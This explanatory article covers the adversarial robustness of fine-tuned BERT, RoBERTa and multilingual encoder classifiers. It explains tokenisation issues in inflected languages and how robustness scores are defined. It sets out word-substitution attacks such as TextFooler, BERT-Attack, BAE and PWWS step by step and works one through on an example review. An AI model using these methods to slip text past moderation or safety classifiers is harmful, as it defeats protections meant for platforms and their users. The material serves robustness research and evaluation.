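# Adversarial robustness of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers in non-English languages, and how it is measured

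## Fine-tuned encoder classifiers and adversarial text

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "acceptable" or "abusive" for a comment. Developers commonly build one by taking a neural network already trained on a large amount of raw text, adding a small output layer, and training the combination on labelled examples. The best-known networks of this kind are BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a retrained version from 2019. The adversarial robustness of such a classifier is its ability to keep the right label when someone rewrites a text to make it fail, in a way that would not change a human reader's choice of label.

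Most of what researchers know about the adversarial robustness of fine-tuned encoder classifiers comes from English. In *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*, Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (2025) point out that attack methods were mostly developed on languages with little inflection, the changes in a word's form that mark case, number, gender, tense or person. English has few such changes, while Polish, Ukrainian and Arabic have many. An attack that swaps one word for another therefore needs to adjust the new word's form far less often in English than in Polish.

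### Learning from hidden words

BERT is an encoder. It turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It uses the transformer architecture, in which every layer updates each token's vector with information from all the other tokens, both before and after it. Generative models of the GPT type use nearly the same architecture, except that each token's vector is updated only with information from the tokens before it.

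Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the network to predict hidden words, a task that needs no human labels. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network predicts each of them from its surroundings. If "hairy" is picked in their example "my dog is hairy", a blank symbol replaces it 80% of the time, a random word replaces it 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and it stays unchanged the remaining 10% of the time. They mix the three because the blank symbol never appears in real text, and a network trained only to fill blanks would be poorly prepared for sentences without any. The training loss is the average of −log p(correct token) over the chosen positions, so it is high when the network gives the correct token a low probability. Attackers later used masked language models, which predict hidden words, to propose replacements for visible ones.

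The original BERT was also trained to judge whether two passages followed each other in the source. Its training text was about 3.3 billion words from English books and Wikipedia. Devlin and colleagues released a base model with 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and a large model with 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture but changes the training. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) dropped the passage-order task, hid different words each time a text was repeated, and used batches of about 8,000 sequences instead of BERT's 256. They also increased the training text from 16 GB to 160 GB. On SST-2, an English sentiment benchmark, the large BERT scored 93.7%. The RoBERTa recipe reached 95.3% on roughly the same text, then 96.4% with ten times the text and five times as many training steps. A study that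 compares "a BERT" with "a RoBERTa" in another language is therefore comparing training recipes and corpora, and the corpus depends on who trained each model.

### Subword pieces

BERT needs a fixed vocabulary, and its 30,000 entries are far fewer than the word forms of any language. Its tokeniser, WordPiece, keeps frequent words whole and splits the others into frequent pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less".

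Inflection makes such splits common. The Polish adjective *nudny* ("boring") changes with gender, number, case and degree, and a form like *najnudniejszymi* ("most boring", instrumental plural) is rare enough that few vocabularies will include it as a single token. A tokeniser might split it into *naj*, *nud*, *niej* and *szymi*, though the exact split depends on the corpus used to build the vocabulary. The network then has to represent the word using four vectors, only one of which relates to boredom. A misspelling can have a similar effect on a common word, since *nudny* may be a single token while *nundy* is split into fragments that rarely occurred together in the training data.

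RoBERTa's vocabulary has 50,000 entries, and its smallest units are bytes rather than characters, so it can encode text in any script without unknown symbols. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter takes two, and most Chinese, Bangla and Tibetan characters take three. A byte vocabulary learned from English splits text in these non-Latin scripts into many small pieces, which is one reason to train a new vocabulary along with a new model.

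### About a hundred languages in one model

Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, is trained like BERT, but on Wikipedia text in many languages. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) describes a 12-layer network with one vocabulary for all languages, no marker for a text's language, and no explicit mechanism that encourages translations to have similar vectors. The languages are linked through the shared vocabulary, so a word piece such as "DNA" has the same vector in English and in Chinese, as *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (2019) notes. Sources list either 102 or 104 languages for mBERT, probably because there are two releases. The Hugging Face model cards give 104 for *BERT multilingual base model (cased)* and 102 for the uncased release.

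XLM-R is the multilingual counterpart of RoBERTa, as mBERT is of BERT, but it was trained on far more text than mBERT. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, used more than two terabytes of web pages in 100 languages. English has 300.8 GiB, German 66.6, Polish 44.6, Arabic 28.0, Czech 16.3 and Bangla 8.4, while Tibetan has none. To keep English from dominating, the training procedure samples language *i*, which has *nᵢ* sentences in the corpus, at a rate proportional to *nᵢ* to the power 0.3. A language with a hundredth as many sentences as English is therefore sampled about a quarter as often.

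| Model | Languages | Pretraining text | Vocabulary | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 16 GB, books and Wikipedia | 30,000 | 12 or 24 |
| RoBERTa | English | 160 GB, adding news and web pages | 50,000 (byte-level) | 12 or 24 |
| mBERT | 102 or 104 | Wikipedia | about 110,000 | 12 |
| XLM-R | 100 | over 2 TB of web pages | 250,000 | 12 or 24 |

Training a network of fixed size on too many languages lowers its accuracy, an effect Conneau and colleagues call the "curse of multilinguality". When they raised the number of languages from 7 to 100, average accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. Languages with little text at first benefited from being trained alongside languages with more, but as languages were added, the harm from sharing the network's limited capacity outweighed that benefit. A wider network recovered part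 of the loss.

The base XLM-R has 270 million parameters and the base BERT has 110 million, but their processing layers are the same in number and width. The difference comes from XLM-R's larger vocabulary table, which has 250,000 entries of 768 numbers each, or 192 million parameters.

### Adding the classification layer

A pretrained encoder produces vectors, not labels. Devlin and colleagues put a special token in front of every text and use its final vector, *h*, as a summary of the whole. For a task with *K* labels, they add a matrix *W* with one row per label and compute

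p = softmax(W h)

The product *W h* gives one score per label, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. Training minimises −log p(correct label) over the labelled examples.

For a two-label task on the base model, *W* has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 entries. Fine-tuning adjusts these and all 110 million pretrained parameters together, usually in a few passes over the labelled data. This takes little compute. Starting from the pretrained model, every result in the BERT paper can be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a specialised Google processor. On small datasets, however, the large BERT sometimes trained badly, so Devlin and colleagues restarted it several times from different random settings and kept the best run. Two classifiers with the same encoder and training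 data can therefore differ, which matters when a study attacks a single run of each model and ranks them by a small margin.

A multilingual encoder can classify text in one language after fine-tuning on labelled examples in another. XLM-R averaged 80.9% accuracy across the 15 languages of XNLI after fine-tuning on English examples only, and 83.6% when the training set was also machine-translated into the other languages.

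### Why encoders are still in use

Fine-tuned BERT models remain useful mainly because they cost less to run than large generative models, which can label text from an instruction alone. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two sentiment and two topic benchmarks. The encoders classified as well or better in many cases, and their cost and latency were one to two orders of magnitude lower. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (2025) also finds them the better fit for most classification tasks.

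The generative models in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison now have successors. All four of its benchmarks are in English, with between 25,000 and 560,000 training texts. The two Polish datasets that Walkowiak and colleagues used are much smaller, with 6,885 and 4,319 texts. A prompted model needs no labelled dataset, so the case for encoders is probably weaker where labels are scarce.

Moderation shows a similar division of labour. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a compact encoder for screening prompts and responses, and claims that it is competitive with generative guard models 23 to 90 times its size. *Opir* (2026) builds its multilingual safety classifiers on newer encoders, mDeBERTaV3 and mmBERT, with training data translated into 23 languages. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) recommends encoders as a lightweight first filter that runs on everything, but acknowledges that large generative guards keep an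 advantage in multilingual transfer and ambiguous cases. All three are developers' accounts of their own systems. *CoPE* (2025) instead proposes a 9-billion-parameter language model for content labelling, which is small for a generative model but much larger than BERT.

New multilingual encoders also keep appearing. *MrBERT* (2026) reports a pretraining corpus of 6.1 trillion tokens, about two thirds of it English. The corpus includes 174 billion tokens of German, 57 billion of Ukrainian, 44 billion of Polish and 37 billion of Czech. The paper's language table does not list Arabic, Chinese, Tibetan, Bangla or Hindi.

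### What counts as an adversarial example

Suppose a Polish sentiment classifier correctly labels the review *Film był nudny i za długi* ("The film was boring and too long") as negative. An attacker then replaces *nudny* ("boring") with *nużący* ("tiresome"), and the review is still clearly negative to a Polish reader. If the classifier labels the new sentence positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example.

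In symbols, let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's label for a text *x*, and *h*(*x*) the label a human reader would give. Start from a text that the classifier gets right, so that *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*). An altered text *x′* is an adversarial example when

h(x′) = h(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x)

An altered text counts as an adversarial example only if a human would still give it the original label. Replacing "boring" with "wonderful" can turn a negative review into one that a classifier calls positive, but the classifier would be right to change its answer. In images, an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, so a human would usually still give the image the same label. Text has no equivalent, because a reader can see any change of wording. Someone has to judge whether the change matters, and since human judges are slow and expensive, most experiments use an automatic similarity score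 instead.

An adversarial edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. For example, replacing "too long" with "too short" in a film review leaves the review negative but changes the complaint. Walkowiak and colleagues use a stricter condition, requiring the text to keep its meaning for a human reader. Requiring only an unchanged label allows more examples to count, which makes attacks look stronger.

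The Polish example also depends on luck, because *film* is masculine and so is the dictionary form *nużący*. If the review had been about a book (*książka*, feminine), the attacker would have needed *nużąca*, and a program that inserted the dictionary form would have produced an obvious grammatical error.

### Levels of attack and kinds of access

Attacks differ in the size of the unit they alter. A character-level attack edits words by swapping two neighbouring letters (*nudny* to *nundy*), deleting a letter, inserting a space, or replacing an l with the digit 1. People can still read the text easily, but a spell-checker may catch the changes. A word-level attack replaces whole words, usually with near-synonyms, as in the example above. If it works properly, every word in the result is a real word in the right form. A sentence-level attack rephrases or adds whole sentences. It might turn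 the review into *Nudziłem się na tym filmie* ("I was bored at this film"), which shares almost no word forms with the original, so the number of altered words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

The boundaries between types of attack are loose in practice. Researchers often class TextBugger as a character-level attack, but only four of its five operations change characters. The fifth replaces a word with its nearest neighbour in a table of word vectors.

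The attacker's access to the victim model (the classifier under attack) matters as much as the unit. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each word's vector. Gradients immediately identify the sensitive words but not their replacements, because moving a vector in the best direction rarely leads to an actual word. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and read the output. Some black-box attacks need the probabilities *p*, which show whether an edit has brought the classifier closer to a mistake even if the label hasn't changed. Others use only the label, so they can't detect this partial progress.

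The same attack can be white-box or black-box, depending on how it is implemented. Walkowiak and colleagues describe TextBugger as ranking words by gradient, which requires white-box access. In their own experiments, however, they used one ranking method for all four attacks they tested. They masked each word in turn and recorded how the classifier's confidence changed, which requires only the model's outputs.

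## How a word-substitution attack works

A word-level attack is a search program that starts from a text the victim model classifies correctly and tries replacements for individual words until the predicted label changes or no words are left to try. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) divides every such attack into four parts. The accompanying software, also called TextAttack, rebuilds 16 published attacks from interchangeable versions of those parts.

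The goal is the condition for stopping. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. All the attacks described below are untargeted. The constraints are the rules that an altered text must satisfy. For example, the new word might have to be the same part of speech as the old one, or the old and new texts might have to get similar vectors from a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. The source of candidates supplies the replacement words, and the search determines which of them the program tries and in what order.

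### Why the search takes shortcuts

Suppose a text has *n* words and each word has *S* candidates. Every position then has *S* + 1 options, the original word or one of its replacements, so the number of altered texts is

(S + 1)ⁿ − 1

where the subtracted 1 is the unaltered text. For a film review of 20 words with 10 candidates each, that comes to about 6.7 × 10²⁰. At a thousand queries (calls to the victim model) per second, trying them all would take about 21 billion years.

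Most attacks avoid this by working out which words matter to the classifier and changing those first. If *y* is the correct label of a text *x*, the importance of the word *wᵢ* is the fall in the correct label's probability when the program deletes that word:

I(wᵢ) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without wᵢ)

Some attacks put a blank symbol in the word's place instead of deleting it. Either way, the score takes one query per word.

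The greedy loop then goes through the words from most to least important, trying every candidate at each word. If one changes the label, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, the loop keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most and moves on to the next word. This takes at most 1 + *n* + *nS* queries, which is 221 for the 20-word review.

The loop never revisits a word, and it scores each replacement only by its immediate effect, so it can miss two swaps that work only in combination. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, and accuracy under a greedy attack is an upper limit on accuracy under an exhaustive search of the same candidates. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared search methods on a BERT classifier of English Yelp reviews. With candidates from word vectors, the greedy loop succeeded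 on 33.7% of texts, using an average of 189 queries per success. Particle swarm optimisation, which keeps 60 altered versions of a text and recombines them, succeeded on 47.2% but needed 20,279 queries.

The choice of candidate words and constraints affected success much more than the search method did. With the same classifier and the same greedy loop, the success rate rose from 33.7% to 54.3% when Yoo and colleagues took candidates from WordNet, a database of English synonyms, and to 91.9% with HowNet, a Chinese and English database that describes words by their units of meaning. The constraints also differed somewhat between the three set-ups. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing attacks as published, because one may beat another only by accepting worse replacements.

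How much the ranking contributes depends on whether the attack limits how many words it may change. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaced the ranking with a random order while holding the share of changed words fixed. BERT's accuracy under attack on English film reviews was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when the attack changed the important words first. Yoo and colleagues set no such limit. With WordNet candidates on Yelp, a random order barely reduced their attack's success, from 54.3% to 53.9%, but raised the share of words changed from 9.4% to 11.2%. With HowNet candidates, success fell from 91.9% to 72.3%, so the order can matter even without a limit.

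### TextFooler

Jin and colleagues called their attack TextFooler. It needs only the victim's label probabilities, and it runs as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, query the victim, and compute the word's importance. If the deletion alone changes the label, add the rise in the new label's probability to the score.
2. Sort the words by importance and remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when".
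3. Take the next word and find its 50 nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
4. Discard any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text. Discard it if the sentence encoder's similarity score is too low. Otherwise, query the victim.
6. If any candidates change the label, return the altered text that is most similar to the original. The attack has succeeded.
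7. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most, provided that at least one lowers it, and return to step 3. If no words are left, the attack has failed.

The table in step 3 contains counter-fitted word vectors. Ordinary word vectors place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" are near each other. Counter-fitting uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. TextFooler uses these adjusted vectors.

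Jin and colleagues describe step 5 in two ways. In their prose, the sentence encoder compares each new version with the original text, but in their pseudocode it compares each new version with the text as altered so far. TextAttack's version of TextFooler follows the pseudocode. This check is more lenient because several small changes can each pass and still add up to a large one.

### One sentence worked through

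Suppose a two-label sentiment classifier gives the review "A slow and clumsy film with a weak ending" a 0.96 probability of being negative (all numbers in this example are invented). TextFooler first deletes each of the nine words in turn.

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| clumsy | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| weak | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| slow | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| ending | 0.94 | 0.02 |
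| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| a, and, with, a (each) | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The loop therefore starts with "clumsy". Suppose the vector table offers "awkward", "ungainly", "inept", "clumsily" and "goofy". The part-of-speech check removes "clumsily", which is an adverb, and the sentence encoder removes "goofy". Substituting "awkward", "ungainly" and "inept" gives "negative" probabilities of 0.74, 0.62 and 0.90, respectively. None of them changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "ungainly", which gives the lowest probability, and moves on to "weak".

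With "ungainly" in place, "feeble" gives a "negative" probability of 0.58, "flimsy" 0.44 and "fragile" 0.31. The last two are below 0.5, so either would change the label to "positive". TextFooler picks "flimsy" because the sentence encoder scores it closer to the original, even though "fragile" gives a lower probability. The result is "A slow and ungainly film with a flimsy ending", which readers would still call negative. The attack has changed two of the nine words, or 22%, and made 16 queries: one for the original text, nine for the ranking and six for the candidates.

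### BERT-Attack

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a pretrained BERT that still predicts words, instead of a vector table, to generate candidate replacements. The attack targets a fine-tuned BERT classifier.

BERT-Attack ranks words in much the same way as TextFooler. It replaces each word in turn with the [MASK] token and records how much the correct label's pre-softmax score falls. It then keeps only a fixed percentage of the most important words.

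To get candidates, the program runs the pretrained BERT on the full text, with no words hidden, and takes the *K* most likely tokens at every position. Li and colleagues explain why the words are left visible with the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" is hidden, "dog" fits just as well, but if "cat" is visible, BERT tends to predict words of similar meaning. Leaving the words visible also means that one run of BERT supplies candidates for the whole text.

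The program then removes stop words from the candidates and, for sentiment tasks, known antonyms. It tries the remaining candidates one by one and stops at the first that changes the classifier's prediction. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word. The program does not check parts of speech, and it applies a sentence-encoder filter only to the finished texts.

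TextFooler's candidates for a word are the same in every sentence, except for those the filters remove. BERT's candidates depend on the surrounding words, so they tend to be grammatical, but a word that fits a sentence isn't necessarily a synonym. In the review above, BERT might produce "quiet" as a replacement for "clumsy". It is an adjective that can describe a film, and no list of antonyms would exclude it, but it changes the meaning of the sentence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their candidates are antonyms or unrelated words.

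When BERT splits a word into *t* pieces, BERT-Attack combines the *K* candidates for each piece in every possible way, which gives *Kᵗ* combinations, and uses BERT to rank them by how natural they look. In English this mostly affects rare words. A Polish adjective split into four pieces would give about 5.3 million combinations with *K* = 48, the original setting. TextAttack's current documentation lists a default of 8 instead of 48, to keep the running time manageable. Li and colleagues found that success rises with *K*, so a study that uses the default probably runs a weaker attack than the published one.

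### BAE and WordNet replacement

BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) also takes candidates from BERT, but it hides the original word first. For "the food was good", BERT may propose "bad", which is grammatical but reverses the meaning. BAE therefore filters BERT's top 50 suggestions, removing those with the wrong part of speech, those that a sentence encoder scores as too different from the original, and, in sentiment tasks, known antonyms. BAE can also insert words next to existing ones.

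On BERT classifiers, the version of BAE that only replaces words is usually weaker than TextFooler. It left BERT with higher accuracy on six of the seven datasets that Garg and Ramakrishnan tested, although they describe TextFooler as only "sometimes" stronger. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 44.1% under this version of BAE and to 30.7% under TextFooler. When BAE could both replace a word and insert one beside it, accuracy fell to 19.2%.

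Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BAE's candidate words have little effect on BERT classifiers because the model that proposes the words and the model under attack started with the same parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, since BERT-Attack has the same overlap and works well. BAE's stricter filters probably explain part of the difference.

PWWS, an attack from 2019, takes its candidate replacements from WordNet. It ranks words by multiplying the effect of blanking out each word by the effect of that word's best replacement, so a word that matters but has no useful synonym ranks lower. Trying the replacements before ranking takes more queries. With WordNet candidates on Yelp, Yoo and colleagues measured 395 queries per success and a 58.2% success rate for this ranking, compared with 238 queries and 54.3% for ranking by deletion. The original PWWS also swaps names of people and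 places. TextAttack's version does not, because this would require the full dataset and its labels in advance, according to the software's *Attack Recipes API*.

| Attack | Ranks words by | Source of candidates | Main checks during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | deleting them | counter-fitted word vectors | part of speech, sentence encoder |
| BERT-Attack | masking them | BERT, with the word visible | antonym list for sentiment, limit on words changed |
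| BAE (replacement only) | deleting them | BERT, with the word hidden | part of speech, sentence encoder, antonym list for sentiment |
| PWWS (TextAttack version) | masking them, times the best swap | WordNet | stop words only |

### What the attacks did to English BERT in 2019 and 2020

Jin and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned base BERT on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Li and colleagues used the same samples for four of the datasets, so the two papers' results on those four can be compared. Accuracies and shares of words changed are percentages.

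| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | Words changed | After BERT-Attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | not tested | not tested |
| AG's News topics | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 10.6 | 15.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0 or 95.6 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
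| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 15.5 | 1.1 |

BERT classified nearly every text correctly before the attack but misclassified most of them under it. It still did better than the older networks that Jin and colleagues tested, one of which saw its accuracy fall to 0.0% on IMDB. BERT-Attack's main advantage over TextFooler was that it changed fewer words. On fake news detection, the two attacks reduced accuracy to similar levels, but BERT-Attack changed roughly 10 words per article and TextFooler roughly 100.

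The published Yelp figures are inconsistent. In Jin and colleagues' results table, accuracy falls from 97.0% to 6.6%, but in their text it falls from 95.6% to 6.8%. Li and colleagues reprint the TextFooler result as a fall from 95.6% to 6.6%, with 12.8% of words changed instead of 13.9%. They also say their own attack reduces average accuracy to below 10% while changing fewer than 10% of words, but the average over the four classification datasets in the table is 10.7%, and the attack changed 15.4% of words on AG's News. These discrepancies don't affect the overall result, but differences of a point or two between attacks mean little.

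Results reported under the same dataset name may not be comparable. Garg and Ramakrishnan also report TextFooler's effect on BERT for "IMDB", but their figure is 32.0%, compared with 13.6% in the table. Their IMDB texts average 18 words, and they trained on only 900 of them and attacked 100.

Morris and colleagues ran their own version of TextFooler on their own BERT classifiers. It changed the label of 79.5% of correctly classified AG's News texts, compared with 86.7% originally. On IMDB it changed the label of every correctly classified text, compared with 85.0% originally, though they attacked only 100 texts. Their version accepts replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues reported a minimum of 0.7. Two studies that name TextFooler may therefore have run noticeably different attacks.

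### The parts that assume English

An attack built for English will often run on another language without crashing but can still give wrong results. It may find too few valid replacements, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is, or accept replacements that change the meaning or break the grammar, which makes the classifier look less robust.

The most basic assumption is that spaces separate words. Every attack above begins with a list of words, which an English program gets by splitting the text at spaces and punctuation. Chinese and Tibetan don't put spaces between words, so a separate program has to predict the boundaries. If it gets one wrong, the attack may delete half a word and compute an importance score for a fragment that has no synonyms. The share of words changed therefore also depends on that program. Arabic does use spaces, but "and" and "the" attach to the word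 that follows, so a single item between spaces can contain three English words.

The attacks also need a synonym resource. WordNet is English, and TextFooler's counter-fitted vectors were adjusted with English synonyms and antonyms. An attacker without such a resource can use ordinary word vectors, but these put antonyms among the nearest neighbours. Any language with its own BERT already has a masked language model, so BERT-Attack and BAE are easier to move to a new language than TextFooler. But both still use an antonym list for sentiment tasks, and without one they may replace "good" with "bad" and count the result as a success.

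English has little inflection, so a replacement word usually fits the sentence unchanged. Even so, Jin and colleagues list grammatical errors among TextFooler's common faults. In one example, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is a poor synonym for "shows", and it also lacks the ending the sentence needs. The part-of-speech check can't catch this, because both words are verbs. Wrong endings are far more common in Polish or Ukrainian, so an attack must either generate the right form of each candidate or discard the many that don't fit. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the new word or the broken grammar caused the classifier to fail.

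A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Without one, an attack may put a noun where the sentence needs a verb. An inaccurate tagger causes the attack to reject good replacements and accept bad ones. English taggers are good, yet TextFooler still turned "A man with headphones is biking" into "A man with headphones is motorcycle", because "biking" can also be a noun. The TextAttack version of TextFooler explicitly allows nouns and verbs to replace each other.

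TextFooler and BAE use a sentence encoder built for English as their last check on meaning. When Jin and colleagues removed this check, BERT's accuracy under attack on film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, partly because the attack could use replacements such as "diction" for "expressive". In a language the encoder wasn't trained on, its similarity scores would have little to do with meaning. A multilingual encoder would help, but it may give equally similar sentences higher or lower scores than the English encoder does, so a similarity threshold chosen for English could reject almost every candidate or almost none.

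## Attack success, accuracy under attack and perturbation rate

An attack program's results on a test set fall into three groups. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels the original text correctly and the altered text incorrectly. It fails if the program runs out of changes to try and the classifier is still right. The program skips texts that the classifier already mislabels. The main robustness scores are ratios of the counts in these three groups.

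### Four scores from three counts

Clean accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier got right before the attack:

clean accuracy = (succeeded + failed) / all texts

The attack success rate leaves out the skipped texts:

attack success rate = succeeded / (succeeded + failed)

Accuracy under attack puts them back in and counts them as errors:

accuracy under attack = failed / all texts

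The share of correct texts that survive is 1 minus the attack success rate, so

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Subtracting this from clean accuracy gives the accuracy drop:

accuracy drop = clean accuracy × attack success rate = succeeded / all texts

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* works through a real run on 200 English film reviews, with an older type of network as the victim. The program skipped 43 reviews, failed on 29 and succeeded on 128. Clean accuracy was therefore 157/200, or 78.5%, the attack success rate was 128/157, or 81.5%, and accuracy under attack was 29/200, or 14.5%. The drop was 64 percentage points. (The page later refers to "157 successful attacks", but 157 is the number attempted.)

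These identities also help to find misprints. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training BERT to resist word substitutions, reports one result in two tables. Both tables give a clean accuracy of 85.8% and an accuracy of 39.0% under TextFooler, which implies an attack success rate of 54.5%. One table gives 54.55%, but the other gives 56.97%.

The identities assume that the attack skips texts the model already misclassifies, so these still count as errors. If a study instead alters every text, the model may classify some of the misclassified ones correctly by chance. Accuracy after the attack is then higher than the formula predicts, and a reader can't calculate the exact success rate from the accuracies.

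### Equal drops, different success rates

Suppose an attacker runs the same attack on two classifiers, using the same 1,000 texts (the numbers are invented).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 100 | 400 |
| Succeeded | 360 | 360 |
| Failed | 540 | 240 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy drop | 36 points | 36 points |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy under attack | 54% | 24% |

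The attack turns 360 of each model's correct answers into wrong ones, but this is a larger share for Model B, which had far fewer correct answers before the attack. If a study reported only the drop in accuracy, the two models would look equally robust.

Which score to use depends on the question. Accuracy under attack estimates how often a deployed classifier would be right if someone attacked every text it received. The success rate estimates how likely an attacker is to overturn a correct prediction, so it comes closest of the three to measuring robustness separately from accuracy. The drop in accuracy measures how many correct predictions are lost per hundred texts. It can't exceed clean accuracy, so a poor classifier can't have a very large drop.

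The same pattern appears in published results. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) attacked sentiment classifiers with replacement words from a masked language model. Accuracy fell from 99% to 60% for MARBERT, an Arabic model, and from 87% to 47.8% for mBERT. The drops are almost identical, at 39 and 39.2 points, but the implied attack success rates are 39.4% for MARBERT and 45.1% for mBERT.

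Models with the same accuracy under attack can also differ in attack success rate. In Formento and colleagues' results, three versions of BERT all have an accuracy of 32.6% under BERT-Attack, but their clean accuracies are 86.0%, 86.8% and 87.6%. The attack's success rate is therefore highest against the version with the highest clean accuracy, though only 0.7 points higher than against the version with the lowest.

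Accuracy under attack can improve even when the attack success rate rises. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, and their results include a small example. They fine-tuned models to detect biased English text, either directly on 600 examples or after a first round of training on a related dataset. For GPT-2-medium on gender bias, the extra round raised clean accuracy from 74.3% to 80.6%, the attack success rate from 45.2% to 49.1%, and accuracy under attack from 40.8% to 41.0%.

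### Names and percentages that vary between papers

Some sources define "attack success rate" differently from the formula above. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses the term for the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. By that definition, the success rate in the film-review run would be 64.0% instead of 81.5%. OpenAttack, another attack toolkit, divides successes by the number of attacked instances, so its figure matches the usual one only if those instances exclude texts the model misclassified before the attack. The formula in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* divides by "Total Number of Adversarial Attempts", which leaves unclear whether skipped texts count as attempts.

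Percentage changes are similarly ambiguous, because some papers report percentage points and others report relative changes. When Alajmi and colleagues write that an attack reduced accuracy by 92%, they mean it fell from 94% to 2%, which is a drop of 92 percentage points but a relative loss of 98%. Turbal and colleagues report relative changes, so their "20.4% increase" in GPT-2's attack success rate is a rise from 39.7% to 47.8%, or 8.1 points. They attribute this result to the hate speech dataset in their text but list it under gender bias in their table.

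### Two meanings of perturbation rate

The perturbation rate measures how much the attacker had to change, which none of these scores takes into account. It has two common definitions.

Most work on English uses the share of words changed: the number of replaced words divided by the number of words in the text. The alternative is based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first *i* characters of the original and the first *j* characters of the altered text. Then d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, and otherwise d(i, j) is the smallest of

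d(i−1, j) + 1 (delete a character)

d(i, j−1) + 1 (insert a character)

d(i−1, j−1) + 1 (substitute a character), or + 0 if the two characters are the same

The distance is the value the recursion above gives for the two complete texts. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a rate between 0 and 1. Some authors may divide by the length of the original instead. Alajmi and colleagues define their perturbation rate with this recursion, which gives a raw count, but they report percentages without stating the divisor.

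The earlier Polish review, *Film był nudny i za długi* ("The film was boring and too long"), has six words and 25 characters, including spaces. An attacker might replace *nudny* in any of these ways:

| Replacement for *nudny* | Share of words | Character edits | Normalised Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nundy* (misspelling) | 1/6 = 16.7% | 2 | 2/25 = 8.0% |
| *nużący* ("tiresome") | 1/6 = 16.7% | 3 | 3/26 = 11.5% |
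| *nieciekawy* ("uninteresting") | 1/6 = 16.7% | 8 | 8/30 = 26.7% |

The share of words changed is the same in all three cases, while the edit distance more than triples. The edit distance mostly reflects spelling. *Nużący* scores lower than *nieciekawy* because it shares more letters with *nudny*, regardless of meaning. A perturbation rate is therefore nearly useless without a definition, and a share of words can't be compared with an edit distance.

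### How the language changes the rate

In inflected languages, replacing one word can require changes to others. In English, replacing "film" with "production" in this review changes one word out of seven, or 14.3%. In Polish, *film* is masculine and *produkcja* is feminine, so the verb and both adjectives must also change, giving *Produkcja była nudna i za długa*. Four of the six words change, or 66.7%. The normalised edit distances are closer, at 23.7% for English and 38.7% for Polish, because three of the four Polish changes affect only an ending.

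An attack that ignored grammatical agreement would leave the other words unchanged and have a perturbation rate of 16.7%. This lower rate would count as a better score even though the sentence is ungrammatical, so a low perturbation rate in an inflected language may be a sign that the attack ignores agreement.

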